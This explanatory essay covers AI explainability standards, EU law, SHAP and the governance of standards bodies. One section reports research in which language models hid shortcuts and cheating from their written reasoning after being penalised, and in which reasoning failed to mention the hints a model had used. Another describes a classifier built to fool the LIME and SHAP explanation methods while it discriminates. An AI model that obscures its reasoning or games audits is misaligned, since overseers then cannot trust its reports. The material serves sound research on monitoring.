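For each level, an assessor checks whether the required feature is demonstrably present. Two assessors should usually agree, so the test is repeatable. But under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group. A supplier could comply by writing a manual for loan officers and offering applicants nothing. Winfield and colleagues therefore say that a claim of compliance alone is misleading, and they want suppliers to report the level reached for each group.

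Checking that an explanation is present also doesn't measure its quality. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of *honest* information, but gives assessors no procedure for checking whether an answer to "why did you just do that?" is honest. When Winfield and colleagues wrote, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A chatbot can now fluently answer the questions at both levels, which makes those levels much easier to reach but doesn't make the answers more honest.

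### Who can demand an explanation under the AI Act?

Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act, so three of its articles bear on the loan.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is meant to inform deployers, such as a bank that uses an AI system. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

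Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that whoever oversees it, such as a loan officer, can interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the applicant herself can require the bank to give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, says the explanation should give her a basis for exercising her rights. Article 86 covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover AI in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

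An applicant has a right to an explanation from the bank, but the bank may know little about the software beyond what the provider told it. If the provider gives the bank little information under Article 13, applicants can learn less under Article 86.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published before the Act's adoption by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, legal opinion had shifted towards finding a right to explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this right in February 2025, after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Giving the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but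 explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

The phrase "actually applied" comes closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in Article 86. But this GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so if the loan officer really makes his own decision after seeing the estimate, the applicant may be able to rely only on Article 86.

| Source | Force | What an assessor can check directly | What needs judgement |
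|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | Guidance | No fixed test | How understandable and accurate an explanation must be |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Guidance | No fixed test | Which method suits which audience |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary requirements | Whether a feature is present | Whether its answers are honest |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Legal duties of the provider | Whether the instructions contain the listed information | Whether the system is "sufficiently transparent" |
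| AI Act, Article 86 | Legal duty of the deployer | Whether the person received an account of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Whether the account is "clear and meaningful" |

The binding requirements for explainability are vague compared with the most precise ones, which are voluntary. CEN is drafting European standards on transparency and human oversight that could make the AI Act's duties to deployers more precise.

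### How one attribution method works

To explain an estimate from a complicated model, a bank often uses a feature-attribution method, which assigns each input a share of the result. SHAP, one of the most common, uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among cooperating players. It treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

SHAP starts from default values, such as those of a typical applicant, and measures how the estimate changes as it puts the real values back. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the software uses only debt and time in the job:

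| Real values used | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Her debt only | 11% |
| Her time in the job only | 7% |
| Both | 17% |

If SHAP puts her debt back first, debt adds 6 percentage points and time in the job adds another 6. If it starts with time in the job, that adds 2 points and debt adds 10. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

- Debt: (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points
- Time in the job: (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 points

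The shares add up to 12 points, the difference between her estimate and the typical applicant's. Twenty pieces of information can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software normally has to sample the orders or use a mathematical shortcut.

A loan officer could easily misread the result. Debt has a share of 8 points, but if the woman's recorded debt fell to the typical level, her estimate would fall by 10 points, from 17% to 7%. The shares also depend on the values used for comparison. If the bank compared her with typical people who had just changed jobs, the starting point would be 7%, and debt would get all 10 points and time in the job none. Both calculations describe the same model correctly, and SHAP provides no rule for choosing which comparison she should receive.

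Other methods can give yet another answer. LIME, for example, queries the model about many slightly altered applications and fits a simpler model to the results. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that leading methods often disagree, and that practitioners tend to resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

### Testing an explanation

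A common test of **faithfulness** is to remove whatever the explanation ranks as important and see how much the output changes. Phillips and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gradually deleted the most important pixels from a picture and watched the classifier's score fall. In the loan case, replacing the woman's debt with a typical figure lowers the estimate by 10 points, while replacing her time in the job lowers it by only 6, which supports the explanation's ranking.

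But the score may fall just because a picture with pixels removed is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier on the damaged pictures. They found that many popular methods identified important pixels no better than chance. Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations of a trained network with explanations of the same network after scrambling its internal settings. Some methods produced nearly the same explanation for both, so those explanations could hardly have reflected what the network had learned.

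An explanation can also predict a system's decisions well but give the wrong cause. If ethnic origin and postcode are closely linked in a city, a rule based on postcode might match nearly all the refusals of a model that uses ethnic origin. The rule would then have what ISO/IEC calls "behavioural accuracy", a match between an explanation and the system's decisions.

To test **stability**, researchers change the input slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. Two applicants whose debts differ by €10 should normally receive similar reasons. Stability is not enough by itself, because a bank could pass the test by sending every applicant the sentence "We considered your finances carefully", which explains nothing. If the model does treat two nearly identical applicants differently, a faithful explanation should show it.

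Testing whether explanations are useful requires human participants. In some tests, participants see an explanation and then predict what the system will do with a new or altered case. In others, researchers compare how well people do a task, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with and without explanations.

People may do well on one test of an explanation's usefulness and badly on another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because too much information distracted them.

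Later work suggests that the result depends on the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the explanations made the answers much easier to check. By that standard, the sentence about €14,000 is a good explanation, because the applicant can check it against her bank statements.

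### Explanations that hid discrimination

A provider could also design a system to pass inspection. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack, published in 2020 by Dylan Slack and colleagues, on explanation methods that work by altering inputs, including LIME and SHAP. Many of the altered applications look unlike real ones, and might describe, for example, a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Slack's team built a classifier that recognised these unrealistic applications and made unbiased decisions about them, while still discriminating against real applicants.

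One version classified people as good or bad credit risks by sex alone. The explanation methods could be manipulated into attributing its decisions to the size of the loan repayments relative to income instead. An auditor who relied on them would have seen a legitimate-looking reason for a clearly unlawful rule.

The attack still shows what can go wrong, but in 2021 Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja showed that LIME and SHAP resist it better if they generate more realistic applications. An auditor could also skip the explanation, change only the sex on real applications and see whether the decisions change. This test would probably have exposed this classifier, because the altered applications would still look normal. The test would be less effective against a system that inferred sex from other details.

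### When a model writes its own explanation

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning is also model output, and training can change it without changing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It may therefore not be the explanation an applicant or assessor wants, even if it looks like one.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a case of this. During one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning could have mistaken this change for better behaviour. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

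Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already produced the same effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide those plans and kept cheating.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

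A readable explanation is therefore weak evidence that a system meets any criterion about the real reasons for its decisions. If a standard rewards reasoning that reviewers find sensible, providers may train their models to produce such reasoning, which is another case of a metric becoming the target.

A better test is to change something in the input and see whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the method still works. For example, an auditor could change only the surname on a loan application. If the decision changes and the written reasoning never mentions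 the name, the reasoning is unfaithful. If the decision stays the same, the auditor has ruled out only the surname as a hidden reason.

### Is good performance enough?

Since explanations are hard to verify, perhaps standards should ask for good test results instead. The philosopher Alex John London defends a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience showed that it was effective. If an accurate diagnostic system saves more patients than a less accurate one that doctors can explain, it seems perverse to insist on the explanation.

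Human explanations are also a fairly low standard of comparison. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgements and concluded that these explanations are largely unreliable. For example, a loan officer who refuses an applicant on instinct may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

Developers do not always have to choose between accuracy and explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that models simple enough for people to read often perform as well as opaque ones. For high-stakes decisions, she would allow an opaque model only if nobody can find an equally accurate readable one. A short scoring table for loans would need no SHAP values, because people could see from the table how the lender reached each decision.

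The main reply to London is that good average performance gives an individual no way to contest her own case. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know why a company made them. If the bank's software is right about 95% of applicants, the woman still wants to know whether she is one of the other 5%. The software may have worked exactly as it did in testing, since the error was in the bank's records.

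In London's medical example, unlike the loan example, the patient and her doctor both want the treatment to work, so evidence that it usually works gives her a good reason to accept it. The bank wants to avoid bad loans and may lose little by refusing a few good customers, but each of those customers loses a loan. Test results can justify the bank's reliance on the software, but they don't justify asking a rejected applicant to accept its mistakes without a chance to correct them. For software that detects cracks in railway track, performance probably matters far more than explanations, although engineers may still want explanations to predict how it will fail in untested conditions.

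An applicant can contest a refusal without a full account of the model. Sandra Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are enough, and companies can provide them without revealing how their software works. But many counterfactuals can be true at once. "If you had been in your job for ten years and earned twice as much, we would have approved the loan" might be accurate, but it would not have led the woman to the outdated entry. The bank should therefore also give her the main facts it used. It can test the counterfactual before sending it by entering debts of €5,000 and checking that the software approves the loan.

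## Does the language of trustworthiness hide disagreements about values?

A committee writing a standard on explanations must decide whether a bank, when it explains a decision to a customer, may leave out facts the customer cannot change. The answer depends on how the committee weighs giving useful advice against the chance of revealing discrimination, so no experiment will settle it. People who disagree about this can all support "trustworthy AI". The phrase hides their disagreement if readers of the finished standard can't tell that someone made a choice, or who made it.

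### Four ways to treat a value choice

A committee can make a value choice openly, make it without saying so, leave it to the provider, or require the provider to disclose how it chose. The documents described so far include examples of each.

| What the committee does | Example | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the choice openly | Under prEN 18283, the draft on bias, providers must look for groups at risk starting from the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter | Argue for a different list |
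| Makes it without saying so | ISO/IEC TR 24028 defines harm as injury to health, or damage to property or the environment | Object, but only after noticing what is missing |
| Leaves it to the provider | Under CEN's draft on logging, the provider decides how much traceability its system needs | Complain to the provider, after finding out what it decided |
| Requires disclosure | Under the final draft of ISO/IEC TS 12791, an organisation must justify its tolerances and tell stakeholders if a system works better for some groups | Dispute the stated reasons |

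The definition of harm is the clearest case of a hidden choice about values. ISO/IEC could have chosen a broader definition, like CEN's, which covers fundamental rights. But ISO/IEC's definition looks like vocabulary, so an engineer could vote for it without thinking about politics.

A standard that leaves a choice to the provider does so openly, since anyone who reads the clause can see who decides. A problem arises later if a buyer sees the finished product and assumes that the committee made the choice.

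European law encourages that assumption through the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products to show that they comply with EU rules. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that before the AI Act nobody had used the mark to certify compliance with fundamental rights. They argue that technical standards cannot certify such compliance, because a violation depends too much on context and a judge has to determine it. Unlike a toaster, which is normally as safe in one kitchen as in another, software that screens job applicants may be lawful at one employer and discriminate unlawfully at another that could easily have used a less harmful method.

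This is right about indirect discrimination but probably too strong as a general rule, since a laboratory can test whether software marks down CVs because the applicants are women. Gornet and Maxwell also think standards can usefully encourage good AI governance in companies. But buyers who know the CE mark from products such as toasters will expect too much of it on hiring software.

### Who should make the choice?

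*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) sets out what European standards bodies could do about concepts such as fairness. The same scholars criticised the use of acceptable risk as a test of trustworthiness.

**Standards bodies could decide for themselves.** A committee might require false positive rates in recruitment software to differ by at most five percentage points. Providers would know what to aim for, and buyers could compare products. Laux and colleagues object that the decision would lack democratic legitimacy, because standardisation is a technical discourse that tends to exclude the public and non-experts. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it, but that review is carried out by officials and doesn't give the public a vote.

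**Standards bodies could follow whatever consensus they find.** Laux and colleagues studied the history of one major standards body and concluded that it had usually done this. They object that a consensus can be mistaken, so following it may create a false sense of safety. They also object that where there is no consensus, developers or users end up defining what fairness requires. The Commission would then have "kicked the 'AI Ethics' can down the road".

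**Standards bodies could require "ethical disclosure by default".** Laux and colleagues favour this proposal. A standard would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, and people with a legitimate say in each setting would use the results to decide. The supplier of the retailer's screening software would have to publish its error rates for groups A and B. The retailer and its staff representatives could then argue about the gap between 20% and 5% before the retailer bought the software.

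This proposal has problems too. Whoever selects the compulsory tests still makes a value choice, although a smaller one than setting the pass mark. The people affected need power as well as information. Job applicants have no part in choosing the retailer's software, so "local stakeholders" could in practice mean only the retailer. And if each employer decides what gap to accept, applicants' protection will vary by employer, which is odd for a fundamental right.

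New York City's Local Law 144 takes a similar approach. Employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary comparing selection rates across sexes and ethnic groups, but the law sets no pass mark. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 broke it.

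The New York result is stronger evidence against that law's drafting than against disclosure, because the law lets companies decide that the duty does not apply to them, which hardly makes disclosure the default. European drafters have so far moved only partway toward disclosure. Under the draft on bias, providers give their reasons in the technical file, which an authority can demand but a job applicant cannot.

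### From charters to standards and back

Most of the words in these standards predate them. In the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) traces them from ethics charters through the AI Act to the work of JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters quantitatively, studied the legal instruments and then interviewed experts on the committee.

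The analysis of the charters showed that some principles remain specific to certain kinds of organisation, while others have spread throughout the field. It also indicated that organisations use charters to communicate and gain influence.

A principle can spread because people agree about it or because each of them can interpret it differently, and counting the charters that include it does not show which is the case. A bank and a trade union might both list fairness as a principle, but the bank might mean accurate credit scores while the union means equal chances.

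According to Gornet, many value choices end up in technical standards, and even definitions that look technical depend on values. Standards bodies avoid the hard choices by keeping their documents general. The standards therefore "loop back" to the charters, repeating their content without becoming precise enough for a company to act on.

Suppose a charter calls for AI without unfair bias. Legislators then require "appropriate measures" against bias, and a standard requires each provider to determine which measures are appropriate. The standard gives the provider little more guidance than the charter did. But if the Commission cites the standard, following it creates a presumption of conformity.

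In the interviews, Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. This supports a fairly innocent explanation for the general wording. An engineer who has to define fairness by a deadline will probably choose wording that nobody in the room opposes.

The Commission also made the question easy to avoid. Gornet and Maxwell explain that, in its request, it treated trustworthiness as a theme running through every standard and did not ask for a standard on trustworthiness itself. JTC 21 started one anyway, but seems to have dropped the general definition. Similarly, the European Parliament had proposed a list of general principles for all AI systems, taken from the Commission's expert group, but the adopted Act puts them in a recital. A recital can guide a court's interpretation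 but does not bind providers by itself.

In a thesis updated in March 2025, Gornet warned that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. The drafts published since then, such as CEN's on logging, do more than that on procedure. But the warning has been largely accurate about values, since the logging draft still lets the provider decide whether a lost job counts as irreversible harm.

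### "A marketing narrative"

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the Commission's expert group, argued in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), that the group's guidelines were deliberately vague and that companies were using ethical debate as decoration for an investment strategy. He called the story of trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers".

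As evidence, Metzinger cited what happened to the group's "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He had helped to draft them, and they included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed, and then many industry members insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines refer to "critical concerns" instead.

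If Metzinger's account is accurate, the final text hid a disagreement about values. Some members wanted to forbid certain things and others did not, but a reader of the text would learn only that everybody was concerned. Gornet's finding that organisations use charters for influence fits Metzinger's explanation, as does the Commission's interest in market acceptance.

But a document written for commercial reasons can still have substance, just as a restaurant that cleans its kitchen only to attract customers still has a clean kitchen. Metzinger himself thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, though he was not proud of the compromise.

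Later events also count partly against Metzinger. After a public legislative process, the AI Act banned several practices, including some forms of social scoring, so at least one of the deleted red lines returned in binding law. The red line on autonomous weapons did not, because the Act excludes military uses. The vague wording of 2019 delayed the argument about social scoring but did not prevent it. Delay is a less serious charge than Metzinger's, but it may still matter to people whom such systems scored in the meantime.

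### Agreement without a shared theory

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defends leaving principles unsettled. It describes how people who disagree about fundamental principles can still agree on a particular result. One person wants to protect an endangered species because people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without deciding who is right.

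Sunstein sees several advantages in this. People with limited time can reach decisions, nobody has to lose an argument about their deepest convictions, and society can change its mind later without discarding a whole theory.

Standards contain many clauses that people support for different reasons. A trade union might want automatic logs so that workers can prove discrimination, a supplier so that it can defend itself in court, and a regulator so that it can investigate accidents. All three can vote for the same clause on logging. If they first had to agree on what justice requires, they might never publish a standard that gives them the logs.

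Sunstein also describes the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. He calls such agreements incompletely *specified*. For instance, nearly all Americans may support racial equality but still be divided over affirmative action.

"Trustworthy AI" is an incompletely specified agreement, meaning that people accept a principle without settling what it requires in practice. This weakens the defence of leaving principles unsettled, which is that people can then get on with the practical decision. A clause on logging lets them do that, but a requirement that AI be fair settles the principle, at least in words, and leaves the practical decision open.

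Agreeing on a general word can still be worthwhile if someone with authority later decides what it means. Constitutions work this way, with courts gradually deciding what "equal protection" means in disputes where both parties can argue their case. A provider that assesses its own hiring software also decides what "fair" means, but no applicant argues the other side, and the provider has an interest in the answer.

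### Standards for one use at a time

Gornet proposes that standards bodies concentrate on particular uses of AI, so that requirements can depend on the technology and its context. A general standard has to suit both screening software and diagnostic tools, so almost any number a committee set would be wrong for some uses. A committee that deals only with hiring can set specific requirements for it.

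In 1978, long before anyone used AI to read CVs, US federal agencies adopted guidelines that set out the "four-fifths rule" for employee selection. If one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regarded this as evidence of adverse impact, the American term for a disproportionate effect on a group.

The retailer's software shortlists 40% of group A and 16% of group B. Group B's rate is 0.4 times group A's, far below the 80% threshold, so the software fails even though its true positive rate is the same for both groups. Someone who thinks that only equal treatment of suitable people matters can see exactly what to object to. The choice of 80% is somewhat arbitrary, but it is stated openly.

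A narrower scope does not force a committee to face the value choice, however. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for standards efforts in particular fields, such as health care, energy and agriculture, and for measurements of how much AI raises productivity there. NIST (2026) reported that by March 2026 it was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity and co-hosting discussions about barriers to adoption in health care, education and finance. A standard from this work could be specific about how much time a nurse saves and still leave open how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

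### One word under opposed governments

American policy is a good test of whether a shared word can cover opposed aims, because two administrations that disagree about equity have both used "trustworthy".

In December 2020, President Trump signed an order on "trustworthy" AI in federal agencies. Its principles included accuracy, security and transparency. It required agencies to respect civil rights but had no separate principle of fairness. President Biden's October 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI made advancing equity and civil rights one of its main aims. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

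NIST wrote its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) during the Biden administration. The agency warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and expects responsible AI to produce technology that is "equitable and accountable". It also asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks, and to assess the environmental impact of training models.

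In its July 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It also wanted the government to contract only with large language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

NIST has kept the word "trustworthy" throughout. The March 2026 presentation describes a NIST laboratory that aims to transform how "AI system trustworthiness is measured", and lists the revised framework among resources meant to "advance Administration priorities". According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

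The revision is late, or at least slow. NIST describes it only as "in progress" and had apparently not published a draft by early December 2026.

Anyone looking for that draft now has to search under two names. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". By the next day, NIST had renamed its AI topic page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" and the note on "Trustworthy AI", but the subject list in NIST's *Search Publications* now includes "Trustworthy and responsible SI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft of 9 November on attacks against machine learning, discusses the security of "SI systems". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that other agencies have been less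 consistent and that some still write "AI".

Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The government has therefore changed a word without changing what it refers to. NIST could do the opposite with the framework by keeping a term and changing what it means. None of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI mentions diversity, misinformation or the climate, so NIST could leave "Fair, with harmful bias managed" as it is while deleting the explanations and recommended actions that connect fairness to equity.

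This would make little difference for much of the framework, where Sunstein's defence works well. People who disagree about diversity programmes can still agree that software controlling a power grid should withstand an attack, and they can test it together. NIST's work on measurement has continued under a government that rejects part of the thinking behind the 2023 text, and a neutral-sounding word probably helped.

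The language of trustworthiness works badly for fairness. The 1978 guidelines treat a gap like the one between 40% and 16% as evidence of discrimination that an employer may have to justify. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against such unintended effects, arguing that the rules push employers to take race into account. An official who supports the older approach would think the retailer's software fairer if the supplier narrowed the gap, while one who supports the order might regard the adjustment itself as discrimination. Both could ask for AI that is fair, with harmful bias managed, but they would want opposite things from the supplier.

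The shared language of trustworthiness did cover opposed aims, at least on fairness, though it did not hide all of them. The administration was open about what it wanted NIST to delete. It was less open when it asked for "objective" systems, because that word makes a value choice look neutral. For example, if a civil servant asks a chatbot whether a gap in hiring shows discrimination, any useful answer will seem ideological to somebody.

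Trump is more explicit in an executive order from the same day, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, where he names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Under the order, suppliers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Suppliers can meet the duty to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications or evaluations. This is a form of disclosure by default, although the US government's politics are far from those of most European advocates of the idea.

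The administration's supporters could reply that NIST had taken a side first. The 2023 framework presents equity as part of managing risk, much as it presents security, and many Americans would dispute that. The complaint is reasonable, although NIST acknowledged that ideas of fairness differ. Deleting the references won't make the framework neutral, because one that covers harmful bias but omits equity also favours one side. The preference will be harder to see, since readers who have only the new version cannot tell what NIST removed.

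If a company's contract requires "the characteristics of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework", its obligations could therefore change even if the seven characteristics stay the same. The company can avoid this by specifying in the contract either version 1.0 of the framework or which differences between groups it will accept.

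## Who makes the value choices in standards, and who can see them?

The Trump administration announced what it wanted NIST to delete. In Europe, company engineers, consultants, academics and campaigners argue over comparable questions in private meetings of JTC 21's working groups. If they agree to let a provider decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate, a job applicant may not see that clause until the draft is nearly finished, and she normally can't find out who argued for it.

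### How the committee reaches agreement

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. Anyone who wants to help write a European AI standard has to register with one of these bodies or join through a partner organisation, such as a trade union confederation. Galvagna (2023) reports in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that most of the committee's experts are company employees acting as delegates of the national bodies.

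The experts in each working group write a draft and try to reach consensus on it. Gornet describes consensus as requiring everyone to agree. ISO/IEC's own definition requires only that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. Under either definition, a determined objector can delay a clause, so attending every meeting is an advantage.

Anyone can comment during the public enquiry that follows, but only through a national body. The working group normally revises the draft before the national bodies hold their Formal Vote.

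Neither Microsoft nor a trade union has a vote at that stage. But a multinational can have employees in several national delegations, and companies have fought over standards before. Gornet recounts how Microsoft sought international approval for its document format in 2008, although ISO and IEC had already adopted a rival format that IBM supported. The proposal failed at first but later passed through a fast-track procedure, amid accusations of vote-buying and packing committees with supporters. That dispute was about market share and took place outside CEN and CENELEC, so it doesn't show that anyone has done the same with AI standards.

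### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, tried to work out who sits on JTC 21. For *Bias baked in* (2025), it interviewed more than ten people involved in European AI standards and searched social media and public documents. Its sample included 23 people from academia (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%), according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article about the investigation. Those figures imply a sample of roughly 145 people, about three quarters of whom were from neither group. The Observatory concluded that independent experts and civil society are outnumbered and underfunded, and that large companies dominate.

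The European Commission gives a different impression by citing a survey of the committee's experts, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half.

Both counts could be right, because the Commission's group is much broader. If public officials and independents made up 30% of the committee, adding them to the Observatory's 25% would produce a majority. An "independent" could also be a consultant whose clients are technology companies, which is partly why the Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. Each count also has a weakness. The Observatory's method probably missed experts who keep a low profile online, and the experts who answered a questionnaire about diversity may not have been typical. Outsiders cannot easily check the survey, because its results are on a platform that requires a login.

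Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. In Gornet's interviews with committee members, experts from large companies tended to work in teams because their employers had the resources. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money to take part. A company with a team can send someone to every meeting, while a lecturer may have to miss some to teach.

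Participation takes time as well as money for travel and entry fees. Most of the experts Galvagna interviewed said civil society faces prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time commitment, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. She interviewed only a few people, partly because the names of the committee's experts are generally not public. She also held a workshop for civil society groups, but most participants knew too little about European standards or AI to feel confident contributing much.

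To correct the imbalance, EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in standardisation and public funding for that work. The Commission reports this funding as annual averages, which cover all the organisations' work on standards, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
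| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness |

The four organisations have a real presence, and the small firms' representative holds one of the most influential posts. But some small firms sell AI systems, so their representative won't necessarily side with a rejected job applicant. None of the four exists mainly to represent people who face discrimination. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also take part. Galvagna argues that EU law should recognise and fund more kinds of organisation, because the AI Act affects interests that the four do not cover.

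### What outsiders can read

People outside the committee can read its website and a newsletter, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body. CEN and CENELEC's rules limit working documents to participating organisations. Their code of conduct also bars experts from revealing who said what, or whom another expert works for, without that person's consent.

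The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standardisation. Gornet explains that people in the field can believe this because they mean transparency among participants, not towards the public.

Finished standards are hard to access for a different reason, because national bodies sell them. Two non-profit organisations challenged the Commission's refusal to give them copies of some harmonised standards. They lost in 2021 but won on appeal, where the EU's Court of Justice found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, so people should be able to read them.

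The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone can now ask for the text of EN 18286, the quality management standard cited in October 2026, but the judgment does not cover the drafts on bias, oversight and logging, or the minutes that might show why a working group chose one wording over another.

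The public therefore gains its strongest right to read a standard after the committee has made its choices. People can read a draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't show them the alternatives the working group rejected.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents were published, and that interests were better balanced. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2016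 that the Commission must subject their work to "detailed monitoring".

In its February 2026 answer, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but maintained that private organisations may set their own internal rules. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The two bodies replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, and pointed to the website, a LinkedIn group and the newsletter, which then had about 500 subscribers.

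The commercial argument is reasonable for drafts, since someone who has a nearly final draft may not buy the standard. It is much weaker for a list of experts and their employers, which is hardly a substitute for the standard.

The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It pointed out that this requirement would exclude companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because an engineer can disclose her employer and stay on the committee.

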